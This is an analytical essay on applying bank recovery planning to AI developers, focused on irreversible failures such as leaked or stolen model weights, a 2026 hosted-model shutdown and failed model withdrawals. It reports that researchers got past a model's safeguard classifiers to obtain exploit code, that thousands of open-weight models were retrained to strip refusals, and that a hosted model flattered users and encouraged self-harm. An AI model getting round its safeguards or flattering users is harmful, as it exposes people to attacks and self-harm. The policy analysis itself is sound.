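# Recovery planning and irreversible failures at AI developers

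## What bank recovery plans assume and what model weights do not allow

Recovery planning comes from bank regulation. In calm times, a bank writes down how it would restore its finances and keep operating if it came close to failing. Regulators began to require such plans widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when governments had no orderly way to let large banks fail and rescued them with public money.

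Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can also fail in ways that hurt people far outside the company, and some researchers want to apply bank regulators' tools to them. But some failures at an AI developer are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo them, or that undoing them would cost too much or take too long to be useful. Someone who steals a model can copy it and keep it. If a model helps to cause deaths, its developer cannot reverse them by paying money later. Deciding which failures a recovery plan may cover, and which need a check beforehand, starts with what banks' plans contain and assume.

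### What a bank's plan contains

The international standard is *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), published by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. It distinguishes recovery plans from resolution plans. A recovery plan describes how a bank under severe stress could regain its financial strength and stay in business. The bank's senior managers write it and carry it out while the bank is still running. A resolution plan, or living will, guides the restructuring or winding-up of a bank that has failed, with the aim of avoiding severe disruption and any loss to taxpayers. Under the FSB standard, the authorities write the resolution plan, but American law requires the largest banks to draft their own.

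A bank's recovery plan lists options, which typically include suspending dividends and bonuses, raising new capital, selling subsidiaries, and persuading lenders to swap debt for shares. For each option, the bank works out the steps, the risks and the time needed.

The plan also names triggers, which are warning levels the bank sets in advance, such as a credit rating downgrade or a given rate of deposit withdrawals. Under the FSB's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013), staff must alert senior management and the supervisor when the bank crosses a trigger. Nobody has to take a particular action, partly because a visible response can itself frighten the market.

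The plan then sets out stress scenarios, usually two to four, covering trouble at the bank itself and across the whole market. The FSB wants these to be severe but only "near-default", because recovery measures would no longer work after default. Recovery planning therefore excludes by design every situation from which the firm could not recover.

The annex to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014) lists twenty items for a European bank's recovery plan, including an estimate of how long each material part would take. Under the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on overall recovery capacity in recovery planning* (2023), banks add up how much capital their options would restore over 18 months and how much liquidity, or ready cash to meet withdrawals, they would restore over six months. Banks may not count anything twice, so a bank that plans to sell a loan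 portfolio cannot also plan to borrow against it later.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses, and most of it belongs to shareholders. Supervisors compare it with risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's loans and other holdings, with riskier ones counted more heavily. Suppose a bank has capital of 14 against risk-weighted assets of 100 and loses 6 on bad loans. It then raises 2 from investors and sells a business unit that carries 15 of those risk-weighted assets.

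| Step | Capital | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 14 | 100 | 14% |
| After losing 6 | 8 | 100 | 8% |
| After raising 2 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| After selling the unit | 10 | 85 | about 11.8% |

The last row assumes that the buyer pays the unit's book value in cash that carries no risk weight. A lower price reduces the improvement in the capital ratio. If the bank loses 1.5 on the sale, its capital falls to 8.5 and the ratio returns to 10%. The FSB warns of this problem, since prices drop when many banks try to sell at once.

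The calculation depends on several assumptions. The loss is money, so 2 from a new investor replaces 2 of what the bank lost. The managers still own the unit and can sell it. They have the weeks or months that a share issue and a sale take, and someone outside is willing to buy. A central bank can also lend if needed. The FSB bars plans from relying on taxpayers' funds, yet expects banks to have information ready on the central bank lending they could draw on. Finally, the bank keeps most of its business, though it ends up somewhat smaller and with a ratio of 11.8% instead of 14%.

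### What changes with model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that hold its abilities. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Users of a hosted model send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights, so the developer can monitor the use, change the model or switch it off, as happened to two hosted models in June 2026. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not its training data and code are public. Each download works as well as the original and keeps working if the developer deletes its own file, which is why attempts to withdraw published weights have failed. Theft also puts working copies beyond the developer's control, though perhaps fewer at first.

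Once outsiders have copies of a developer's weights, the developer has little to enter in the lower rows of the bank's table. It can raise money and repair the version on its own servers, but neither step makes the outsiders' copies any less capable.

The argument for treating such failures separately can be set out in premises:

1. A recovery plan acts after a failure has begun. It succeeds if it brings the firm, and the people who depend on it, back to something like their earlier state.
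2. That takes a loss that someone can make good and levers that still work after the failure.
3. Once outsiders hold copies of a model's weights, no lever reaches all the copies.
4. Some models' weights could help to bring about catastrophic harm, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or lasting damage to a society, beyond what any firm could compensate.
5. If the weights of such a model escape, a recovery plan can therefore offer only containment, which is action that limits further harm without restoring the earlier state.
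6. Where nothing done afterwards can restore what people stand to lose, the protection has to act beforehand.

For these models, the developer therefore needs a preventive gate, a decision point at which it may not train a model further, deploy it or release it until stated conditions are met.

Most of the dispute is about premise 4. There is no reason for a gate of this kind if a model is too weak to help anyone do serious damage, and whether a given model is that weak has to be measured. The last step also does not strictly follow, because other people's preparations, such as stocks of vaccines, are also made beforehand and could in principle be enough on their own. A gate at the developer has the advantage that the developer controls it, whereas the developer cannot count on the vaccines being available on release day. The conclusion does not settle how strict the gate should be, or imply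 that it should usually block release.

Banks already rely on preparation more than the phrase "recovery plan" suggests. The bank in the example survived a loss of 6 because it started with 14. If it had started with 5, the loss would have made it insolvent before it could use the plan.

### Mehta's attempt to carry the bank rules over

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) develops the banking analogy most fully, giving an AI counterpart to each of six mechanisms from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the financial crisis. Living wills become "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans". A developer would commit in advance to a way of safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model, and drafting the plan would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. Mehta sees a gap here that has recently widened. The AI developer Anthropic included commitments to pause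 or halt in its early safety policy, but replaced them with roadmaps and risk reports in 2026.

Mehta adapts banks' capital buffers into safety buffers, which require more testing, isolation and independent audit for riskier systems. Mehta sizes them by multiplying three factors: the computing power used to train the model, its autonomy, and its reach into other systems and users. Autonomy and reach range from 0 to 1. A hypothetical research agent with training compute of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, autonomy of 0.70 and reach of 0.15 scores about 3.2 × 10²⁵. Because its developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, Mehta instead uses the cautious end of the range, 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the agent in the strictest tier. The developer must then isolate the agent from most of the network, suspend its ability to write to a pipeline that feeds production systems, and stop adding users until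 independent evaluators have examined it.

All of these controls operate on machines that the developer runs, because Mehta limits the proposal to systems that developers use internally and leaves external releases for a second phase. Inside the company, the developer can reduce "reach". Once weights are published, reach depends on what other people do with their copies, so the formula would still yield a number, but the developer could no longer act on most of what it measures.

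Mehta acknowledges that the analogy with finance has limits. An auditor can check a bank's balance sheet, but no accounting identity exists for a model's capability. No market continuously reprices the risk that a developer poses. AI capabilities change in weeks to quarters, while credit cycles take years. If the buffers fail in finance, a central bank can act as lender of last resort, flooding the system with money and lending to banks that can borrow nowhere else. Mehta finds no comparable instrument for when a misaligned AI system (one that pursues ends its developers did not intend) spreads, "which raises the stakes on the ex-ante machinery". This is close to premise 6, and it carries some weight because Mehta advocates the analogy.

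Mehta also raises the concern that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking might look rigorous without the conditions that make them work there. The paper proposes treating the metrics as provisional and testing them in pilot exercises. The concern remains until someone runs those pilots, because the thresholds in the worked example are illustrative and the paper contains no experiments.

### How well recovery works in banking

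So far the comparison flatters the banks. Their plans have had at least one serious test in recent years, and it went badly.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology companies, had assets of roughly $200 billion. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold securities and intended to raise capital, much the same two measures as in the example above. According to the Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank's managers expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The EBA counts liquidity measures over six months, but SVB had about two days, and taking the measures seems to have set off the run. The collapse is weaker evidence against planning itself, since the Federal Reserve also found that SVB had failed its own liquidity stress tests and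 had no workable plan for finding cash under stress.

SVB had filed a living will in 2022. In *Too Scared to Use*, Zhang (2026) asks why the authorities set it aside. By Sunday evening they had guaranteed every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. SVB's failure alone cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion. The Federal Reserve also opened an emergency lending programme for the whole banking system. The programme had about $74 billion in loans outstanding by 19 April, according to the congressional auditor, the GAO (2023).

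Zhang gives two explanations. First, living wills are designed for a single firm in trouble, and they cannot reassure depositors at other banks who wonder whether theirs is next. Second, in the first days of a panic, nobody can tell whether the trouble is confined to one firm, and a wrong guess could do enormous damage, so officials choose the bailout they have used before over a procedure they have never tried.

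Credit Suisse is the better evidence for the second explanation. About a year before the bank collapsed, the Swiss regulator had called its emergency plans "effective and ready to implement", and a later FSB review agreed that the authorities could have carried out a resolution. The Swiss authorities instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, backed by $108 billion from the Swiss central bank. Zhang proposes extending the regime to banks with assets of perhaps $25 billion, so that officials can practice using it when less is at stake.

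The SVB case is a little less clear-cut than Zhang makes it. SVB's living will included the option of selling the whole bank to a buyer that would take on its deposits, and the authorities eventually sold much of SVB to First Citizens Bank in a deal of that type. The blanket guarantee and the emergency lending went beyond the plan. Both episodes concern resolution plans, so they bear only indirectly on recovery plans, but they show how much the outcome depended on a public backstop that the plans were supposed to do without.

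Rescuing the banks does not restore the economy either. A bank can be back at 11.8% while the people around it stay poorer than they would have been without the crisis. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found, across a large set of countries, no significant rebound in output after financial crises, though output partly rebounded after civil wars. Their statistical method is sensitive to small errors in specification, so *Is economic recovery a myth?* re-estimated the effect with a more robust one. It found that an average banking crisis still reduced output by up to 9%, with no recovery within seven years and only weak signs of one later. Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, used data up to 2012 and extended the finding to all types of recession. These results are averages, and some countries have regained their old path.

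One American bank regulator has meanwhile dropped its recovery planning guidelines. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued them in 2016 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. It raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, then lowered it to $100 billion in 2024 and added a requirement to test the plans. In November 2025 it proposed scrapping the guidelines, and it did so in a final rule in March 2026 that took effect on 1 May (OCC, 2026). It also withdrew its examiners' handbook on recovery planning in a bulletin of 31 March (OCC, 2026).

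The OCC's reason was that much of the paperwork is "scenario-dependent or otherwise conjectural" and so unlikely to help when real stress arrives. It estimated the burden at about 32,000 hours a year for each of 21 banks and the total saving at about $20 million a year. Critics replied that the 2023 failures showed a need for stronger planning, that bankers without a plan may panic, and that the agency had offered no data. They were right about the data; the OCC answered that it relies on supervisory observation and expert judgement. The 2023 failures do not settle the matter, because SVB held a state charter and fell outside the guidelines. The OCC still expects every bank to keep a formal plan for emergency funding, and banks may still write recovery plans if they find them useful.

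A recovery plan for an AI developer would be at least as speculative, with far fewer past failures to draw on. But the OCC's alternative is to trust managers to respond to events as they happen, which works only if the measures available to them are still effective by then.

### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Banks and AI developers differ only in degree in how much time they have to respond to a failure. Depositors withdrew their money from Silicon Valley Bank faster than its managers could act, and published model weights spread faster than their developer can respond. A recovery plan that assumes months to act is unlikely to work in either case.

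The end states of a banking crisis and an AI failure also differ only in degree, as long as the damage is economic. Banking crises leave permanent losses, and an AI failure that set a country back by some years of growth would be the same kind of loss. Mass death would be a different kind, because a country can grow richer than it was before a crisis, even if it never regains its old trend, while people who have died cannot recover. Bank recovery plans also assume that the loss is money, which is true of a developer's lost revenue or ruined balance sheet but not of lost lives.

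A central bank can help a failing bank because it can create the money that the bank lacks, but no institution can make model weights secret again once thousands of people have copies. Governments could still help contain the harm, for example by paying for medical care or for repairs to software that a model has helped to attack.

Bank failures and weight escapes differ most in who has control afterward. SVB's managers lost control of their bank within three days, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took over, ran the bank and then sold it. The FSB wants every such authority to be able to overrule shareholders, move assets to a temporary "bridge" bank and reverse those transfers if necessary. No authority can take over escaped weights in this way. A hosted model is much closer to the bank, because someone can still shut it down as long as nobody copies the weights out.

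## Sorting an AI developer's failures by whether they can be undone

A developer that can still switch a model off may have no control over what people have already done with it. Anyone sorting failures therefore has to consider the harm as well as the model, preferably before an incident, when there is time to discuss disagreements.

Three classes are enough to sort an AI developer's failures. A failure is recoverable if someone can return the people it affects to something like their earlier state soon enough to help them. It is containable if nobody can do that but someone can reliably keep further harm below a catastrophic level. The third class is failures that are neither recoverable nor containable. A developer may rely on a recovery plan for recoverable failures, but containable ones need both a plan and a preventive gate, and those in the third class need a preventive gate. O'Brien,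 Ee and Williams (2023) also acknowledge, in their framework for correcting models after deployment, that recovery may sometimes be impossible.

### Five questions for each failure

1. Who holds the thing that has to change? If the fault is on the developer's own servers, the developer can fix it alone. Otherwise cloud companies, software makers or thousands of strangers may have to act too, and any of them may be slow or refuse.
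2. Can copies multiply? Weights, attack code and viruses can all spread again from a single copy, so removing most of the copies may achieve little.
3. Can anything replace what people lose? Money replaces lost revenue, and one working server does as well as another. Nothing replaces a person who has died.
4. How long does the window for action last? Add up the time it takes to notice the failure, to decide what to do and to do it. A measure counts only if the total is shorter than the window.
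5. Whose recovery counts? The answer can differ for the firm, its users and the victims.

A recovery plan modelled on those used in banking deals with the firm's own recovery. If someone steals a developer's model weights, the developer can fix the security flaw and resume business, which counts as recovery under its plan, but everyone else is still exposed to whatever the thief does with the copy. The register later in this section therefore classifies each failure by how recoverable it is for whoever is worst placed, because a well-insured developer could otherwise call almost any failure recoverable.

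### Two senses of "irreversible"

People use the word "irreversible" for two different things, which Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, separated for environmental law.

In the first sense, an irreversible act destroys an option. Sunstein takes an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in which officials must either preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If they preserve it, they can still allow logging if they later learn that the timber is worth more, but they can't undo the logging once it is done. As long as they are unsure of the costs and benefits and expect to learn more, it is worth giving something up to keep the choice open. Publishing a model's weights is similarly irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps the model hosted can still publish them later.

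In the second sense, a loss is irreversible if the thing lost has no substitute. People who call the extinction of a tiger species irreversible mean that the loss is large and also that it differs in kind from losing any sum of money. Sunstein does not conclude that such things have infinite value, since parents take some precautions for their children and skip others. So a developer can't work out how much to spend on preventing a loss just from knowing that it is irreversible in this sense.

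A failure can be irreversible in one sense but not the other. A developer that publishes the weights of a weak model gives up an option but may destroy nothing precious. If a hosted model helps a user kill someone, the death can't be undone, but the developer keeps all its options, including switching the model off. Publishing the weights of a model that then helped cause mass death would be irreversible in both senses.

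Keeping options open is also not always wise. Sunstein points out that people sometimes do better to limit their own future choices, as Ulysses did before he sailed past the Sirens. This may be true of a developer whose rival has just released a stronger model, which is a reason to write down a gate's conditions well before the launch date.

### Degrees of reversibility

Reversibility depends mostly on cost and time. Verbruggen's *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013) describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with complete irreversibility at the far end. A change's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke the action, and how well something else can substitute for what is lost. The cost of revoking an action depends on when someone tries. An engineer who uploads model weights to a public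 site by mistake can undo the mistake at almost no cost by deleting them before anyone downloads them. After one stranger has downloaded them, the developer may be unable to undo the mistake at any price.

A developer may also be unable to tell whether a remedy has worked. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if the available remedy is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether the remedy is enough. If a thief promises to delete stolen weights, for example, the developer may never know whether the thief did so.

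Because reversibility comes in degrees, "irreversible" means little without a timescale. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) examined 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of the terms and found that about three-quarters never defined them. They distinguish a relative use, in which nobody can reverse a change within a period that matters to people, from a categorical use, in which no reversal is possible at all, as with extinction. An AI developer's register will mostly need timescales of hours and days, rather than the decades or millennia that ecologists and climate scientists often use.

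Sorting failures by whether they can be undone is useful only if "irreversible" means more than that time has passed. Sunstein raises the objection that every act is irreversible because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, for example, never gets the afternoon back. By that standard, a ten-minute outage would belong in the same class as a pandemic.

He answers that it depends on how one describes the act, since any act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. People who worry about irreversible harm mean a large and lasting change for the worse. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody wants a special principle to prevent it. Users who lose an hour to an outage never get that hour back, but most of them can do the same work an hour later.

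One drawback of this answer is that it makes irreversibility partly a judgement about how serious a loss is, so two careful people can sort the same failure differently. If they write down their answers to the five questions, they can at least see where they disagree.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic's experience in June 2026 is probably the best evidence so far of how much a developer can undo with a hosted model. On 9 June it released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got around these safeguards and had Fable 5 identify a number of software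 vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

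Suspending access took several hours. Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension on its status page at 8:50pm, according to the copy in Pulsetic's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models, announced at 9:26pm that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, as IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) records. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script greet Fable 5 about once a minute, and the model answered until 9:58pm. The next attempt failed at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. This log covers only one user, and other customers may have lost access earlier or later. Anthropic presumably spent some of that time reading the order and deciding how to comply.

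The models came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms and the list. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public the next day, after about 18 days without public access.

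Bove describes the result as a return to the status quo of two weeks earlier. That is nearly right, but Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

The episode shows that a developer can stop new use of a hosted model worldwide within hours, repair the safeguards and then restore access. Fable 5's users had no model file to copy. Governments have had much less success at restricting software that people can copy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who noted that earlier attempts, such as the 1990s restrictions on strong encryption, had generally failed.

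The speed also depended on Anthropic obeying an order it publicly disagreed with. Export-control experts told the Miami Herald that the rules do not cover remote access, which is how people use these models. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog suggests that letting a foreigner use Fable 5 may not count as "releasing" the technology. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review (S&P Global, 2026) and said that none was required. A fuller review or a court challenge might have kept the model available much longer.

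The shutdown did not test whether anyone can undo harm, because there was no known harm. Anthropic found that all the other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding, though government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong. If a user had discovered a serious flaw on 10 June and broken into a hospital's network, the intruder would still have had the patients' records and known how to get in after Fable 5 was switched off two days later.

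Something similar happened on a small and apparently harmless scale when users published logs of their Fable 5 sessions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. According to the user owj0421 in *fable5*, a list of such datasets, the main collection had 4,665 entries and about 38,200 downloads by late June. The collection's compilers soon found exact copies under other people's names. CompactAI, in *Glint Research*, asked the owner of one copy to delete it or credit the original. The logs are far less useful than the weights would be, but Anthropic's switch had no effect on them, and even their compilers could not control where they went.

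The shutdown also did harm. Sunstein warns that both options in a decision often carry a risk of irreversible losses, as when a country builds nuclear plants to cut its use of fossil fuels. Defenders used Mythos 5, and Axios reports that its removal stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. If, during those 18 days, attackers broke into a network that Mythos 5 would have helped secure, restoring access on 1 July did not undo the break-in. A developer should therefore ask the five questions about its precautions as well as its failures.

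### A register of six failures

The register below applies the questions to six events. The first five could start at an AI developer or with its model, and the last is the kind of outcome a gate is meant to prevent.

| Failure | Who has to act | Can copies multiply? | Window for action | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to a hosted model | The developer | No | Hours or days | Recoverable |
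| Hosted model with a newly found dangerous ability | The developer and its cloud partners | The weights no, the answers yes | Until someone misuses the ability | Recoverable until then |
| Secretly stolen weights | The thief | Yes | Unknown, and perhaps over before anyone notices | Containable only |
| Openly released weights | Everyone with a copy | Yes | Until the first download | Containable only |
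| Published exploit | The software's maker and every owner of an affected machine | Yes | Until attackers reach unrepaired machines | Containable only |
| Pandemic | Governments, hospitals and the public | Yes, the pathogen copies itself | The first cases | Neither |

A faulty update is the easiest failure to undo. On 17 July 2026 an erroneous demand for usage credits stopped people from selecting Fable 5. Anthropic applied a fix within 16 minutes and closed the incident after an hour and 11 minutes, according to the monitoring service Pingoru (2026). Four days later the company dealt with a spell of errors in 48 minutes, as Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) records. Treating these failures as recoverable assumes that users can wait. If a hospital relied on the model for urgent decisions, an hour's outage could cause an injury that restoring the service would not undo.

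Releasing a hosted model with a dangerous ability is a recoverable failure only if nobody has used the ability yet, and the developer has to check whether anyone has. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, so it can search past requests for a newly discovered technique. A developer that keeps no logs can switch the model off but cannot tell whether anyone had already used the ability.

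If a developer's model weights are stolen, it may not know that its limited time to respond has begun. It can close the security hole and warn governments and likely targets, but it cannot confirm that any stolen copy has been deleted.

Openly released weights count as a failure here only if someone later finds a serious danger in them. Defenders can then prepare for what the model makes possible, although the copies remain. This entry and the one for stolen weights apply only if defenders can blunt the model's worst ability, such as finding flaws that software makers can repair. If the weights could help someone cause mass casualties, nobody could depend on containment, and both entries would change to "neither". A register therefore has to record what a model can do as well as what has happened to it.

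A published exploit, which is working attack code for a software flaw, stops working on each machine whose owner installs the software maker's fix. But the code stays public, and some owners will be slow to install the fix. A published jailbreak, which is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, is easier to deal with if the model is hosted, because the developer can protect everyone at once by updating one classifier. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks, and two of its four criteria concern speed: how much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. The same two criteria would help to estimate how much time there is to respond to an exploit.

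A pandemic belongs under "neither" because by the time an outbreak is a pandemic, containment has already failed in many places, and deaths are permanent. Vaccines and quarantine can still save a great many lives, so a developer should not neglect the response, but it may not treat the response as a substitute for a gate.

### How an incident changes class within hours

The classes describe a failure at one moment. Suppose a developer's testers find at noon that its hosted model can write a working attack on a common type of hospital server. The logs show that no customer has asked for one, so the failure is recoverable, and the developer starts to switch the model off.

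At one o'clock a user who has had the same idea obtains the code. The developer still controls the model, but the code matters more, and the user now has it. If the developer identifies the user quickly, it may still be able to stop the code from spreading. At two o'clock the user posts it online and strangers begin to copy it. The failure can now be contained but not undone, and the server's maker and the staff of every hospital that owns one have to act.

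If the developer moves at the speed Willison measured in June, it switches the model off at 4:38pm, more than two and a half hours after the code became public. The switch works as planned, but at 6pm attackers disable a hospital's systems and a patient dies. For that patient, the failure is neither recoverable nor containable, even if the developer is back in business within the month.

The failure gets worse when the user receives the code, and worse again when strangers receive copies of it. For each entry, a register should name the events that would move it to a worse class and the person who watches for them. Only harm that has not happened yet can move to a better class. Once every hospital has repaired its servers, the code can do no more damage there, but the repairs cannot undo the patient's death.

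Plans should therefore classify a failure by whether it can still be undone once the response is complete. If a developer needs nearly five hours to switch a model off, any ability that could do grave and lasting damage within five hours of its discovery needs a gate, even if the weights never leave the developer's servers.

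## What can still be done once weights are public

One argument for preventive gates is that no measure can reach every copy of a model's weights once outsiders have them. Meta in 2023 and Microsoft in 2024 and 2026 tested this claim by trying to withdraw models that people had already downloaded.

### Three attempts to withdraw a model

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the complete package on BitTorrent, a network whose users download files from one another's computers. Others put copies on public websites, and Meta began sending takedown requests.

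On 20 March 2023, Meta's agent asked GitHub, a code-sharing site, to cut off access to a repository called llama-dl (*Notice of Claimed Infringement*, 2023). The agent said that most or all of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed Meta's copyright. GitHub acted against the whole network of 403 repositories.

The takedown closed 403 pages that could have led people to the model. Meta's legal claim also influenced people willing to respect it, such as a Stanford team that had retrained LLaMA to follow instructions and held back its own weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. But BitTorrent has no central store to delete files from, and a notice to GitHub could not remove copies people had already saved. Within weeks Willison, the programmer who later timed the Fable 5 shutdown, had one of the smaller versions running on a laptop. In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal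 and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), asked Meta what it had done to limit the damage. They warned that models like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors".

Microsoft reacted much faster in April 2024, when its researchers deleted the language model WizardLM-2 a few hours after publishing it because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model and put it back online, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing* reports that the developers apologised and promised to run the test before releasing the model again. By 23 May someone had edited the weights of the smallest version to suppress its refusals. Featherless, a company that runs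 models for customers, offers that edited model on its page *fearlessdots/WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024).

Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 from its own pages, which probably kept the model from people who looked nowhere else, but the untested weights continued to circulate. Microsoft acted within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, yet WizardLM-2's users still had a working model.

The third case is Mage-Flow, a Microsoft model that makes and edits images. Microsoft released it on 22 July 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026), and removed the official pages from Hugging Face around the end of the month for unclear reasons. Versions that other people had converted for home computers stayed up, according to Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*. One user, M-vdBerg, re-uploaded an exact copy of the main model (*Mage-Flow*).

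The removal disrupted developers whose software fetched the model from Microsoft's address, most of whom had presumably done nothing wrong. Microsoft was also in a weaker legal position than Meta because it had released Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files. It therefore had little basis for accusing M-vdBerg of infringement. M-vdBerg offers to delete the copy if a rights holder asks, but other people with copies may refuse.

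Three cases can't show how often withdrawal works, because a withdrawn model that nobody re-uploads doesn't get reported. None of these models was known to be dangerous. A government might pursue copies of a dangerous model much harder than Meta pursued LLaMA, though more people would then have a reason to hide one. The cases suggest that a developer can't count on having even a few hours.

### How widely copies spread

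OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, so this is not a count of people, but it is still far more copies than anyone could trace. Casper and colleagues contrast the model with GPT-4o, a hosted model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. When outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous one, which it could not have done for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b.

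Many copies now differ from the model that the developer released. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained to disable their safeguards, and Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* puts the number at 7,000. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. To withdraw an open-weight model, a developer would have to find the altered versions as well as the exact copies, and the altered versions may have new names.

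### Platforms, patches and provenance marks

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls that a developer has over a hosted model, from limiting requests to shutting the model down, and notes that the developer loses all of them over any copy that someone downloads. Other people hold most of the controls that remain.

Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can act soonest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judges that removing a model from these sites significantly hinders many casual malicious users. Motivated people can still find a copy elsewhere or use one they have saved. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, similarly says that the main remaining control lies with distribution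 platforms and the companies that deploy downloaded models, because they can check who their customers are and watch for abuse.

How much removal helps therefore depends on whom the developer is worried about. It may stop someone who acts on impulse and gives up when the first link is dead, but it does little against a criminal group that downloaded the model on the first day.

A developer can also publish a repaired version. Companies that have built products on the model may well install it, particularly if the original has a security flaw that puts their customers at risk. But Bengio and colleagues note that the developer cannot guarantee that users will switch to the new version, as it could with a hosted model. Anyone who wants the model for its dangerous ability will keep the old file.

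Provenance marks help trace a model or its output. A developer can hide a signal in the weights so that investigators can recognise even a modified copy, and researchers can sometimes infer which original a model descends from. Other marks are in the text or images that a model produces. A host can add those on its own servers, but someone who runs the model at home can leave them out or retrain the model to stop producing them. According to Tse and colleagues, people can defeat all these marks with some effort, but the marks still make anonymous misuse harder. A mark does not prevent an attack, though it may help the police work out afterwards which model the attackers used.

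### How quickly licence restrictions disappear

A licence can forbid uses such as surveillance, and it gives the developer a legal claim against people who break it. This works best against well-known companies with something to lose. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Japanese language model, argues that people who intend misuse may ignore the restrictions, which then mainly burden responsible users. The model's developers chose a standard open-source licence instead. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of 500 leading models had permissive licences, which allow almost any use, while 17.8% had custom licences that included rules on use.

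Where a developer does set restrictions, they tend to stop being visible as people adapt the model. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this. In an October 2025 snapshot of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face, the researchers found 1,033,781 links in which one model derives from another, for example through retraining, compression or merging with another model. They identified 1,916 original models whose licences restricted use on ethical grounds and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten generations. They used a program to classify the licences. In a hand-checked sample, 96% of the restrictions the program flagged were real, and it caught 91% of those present.

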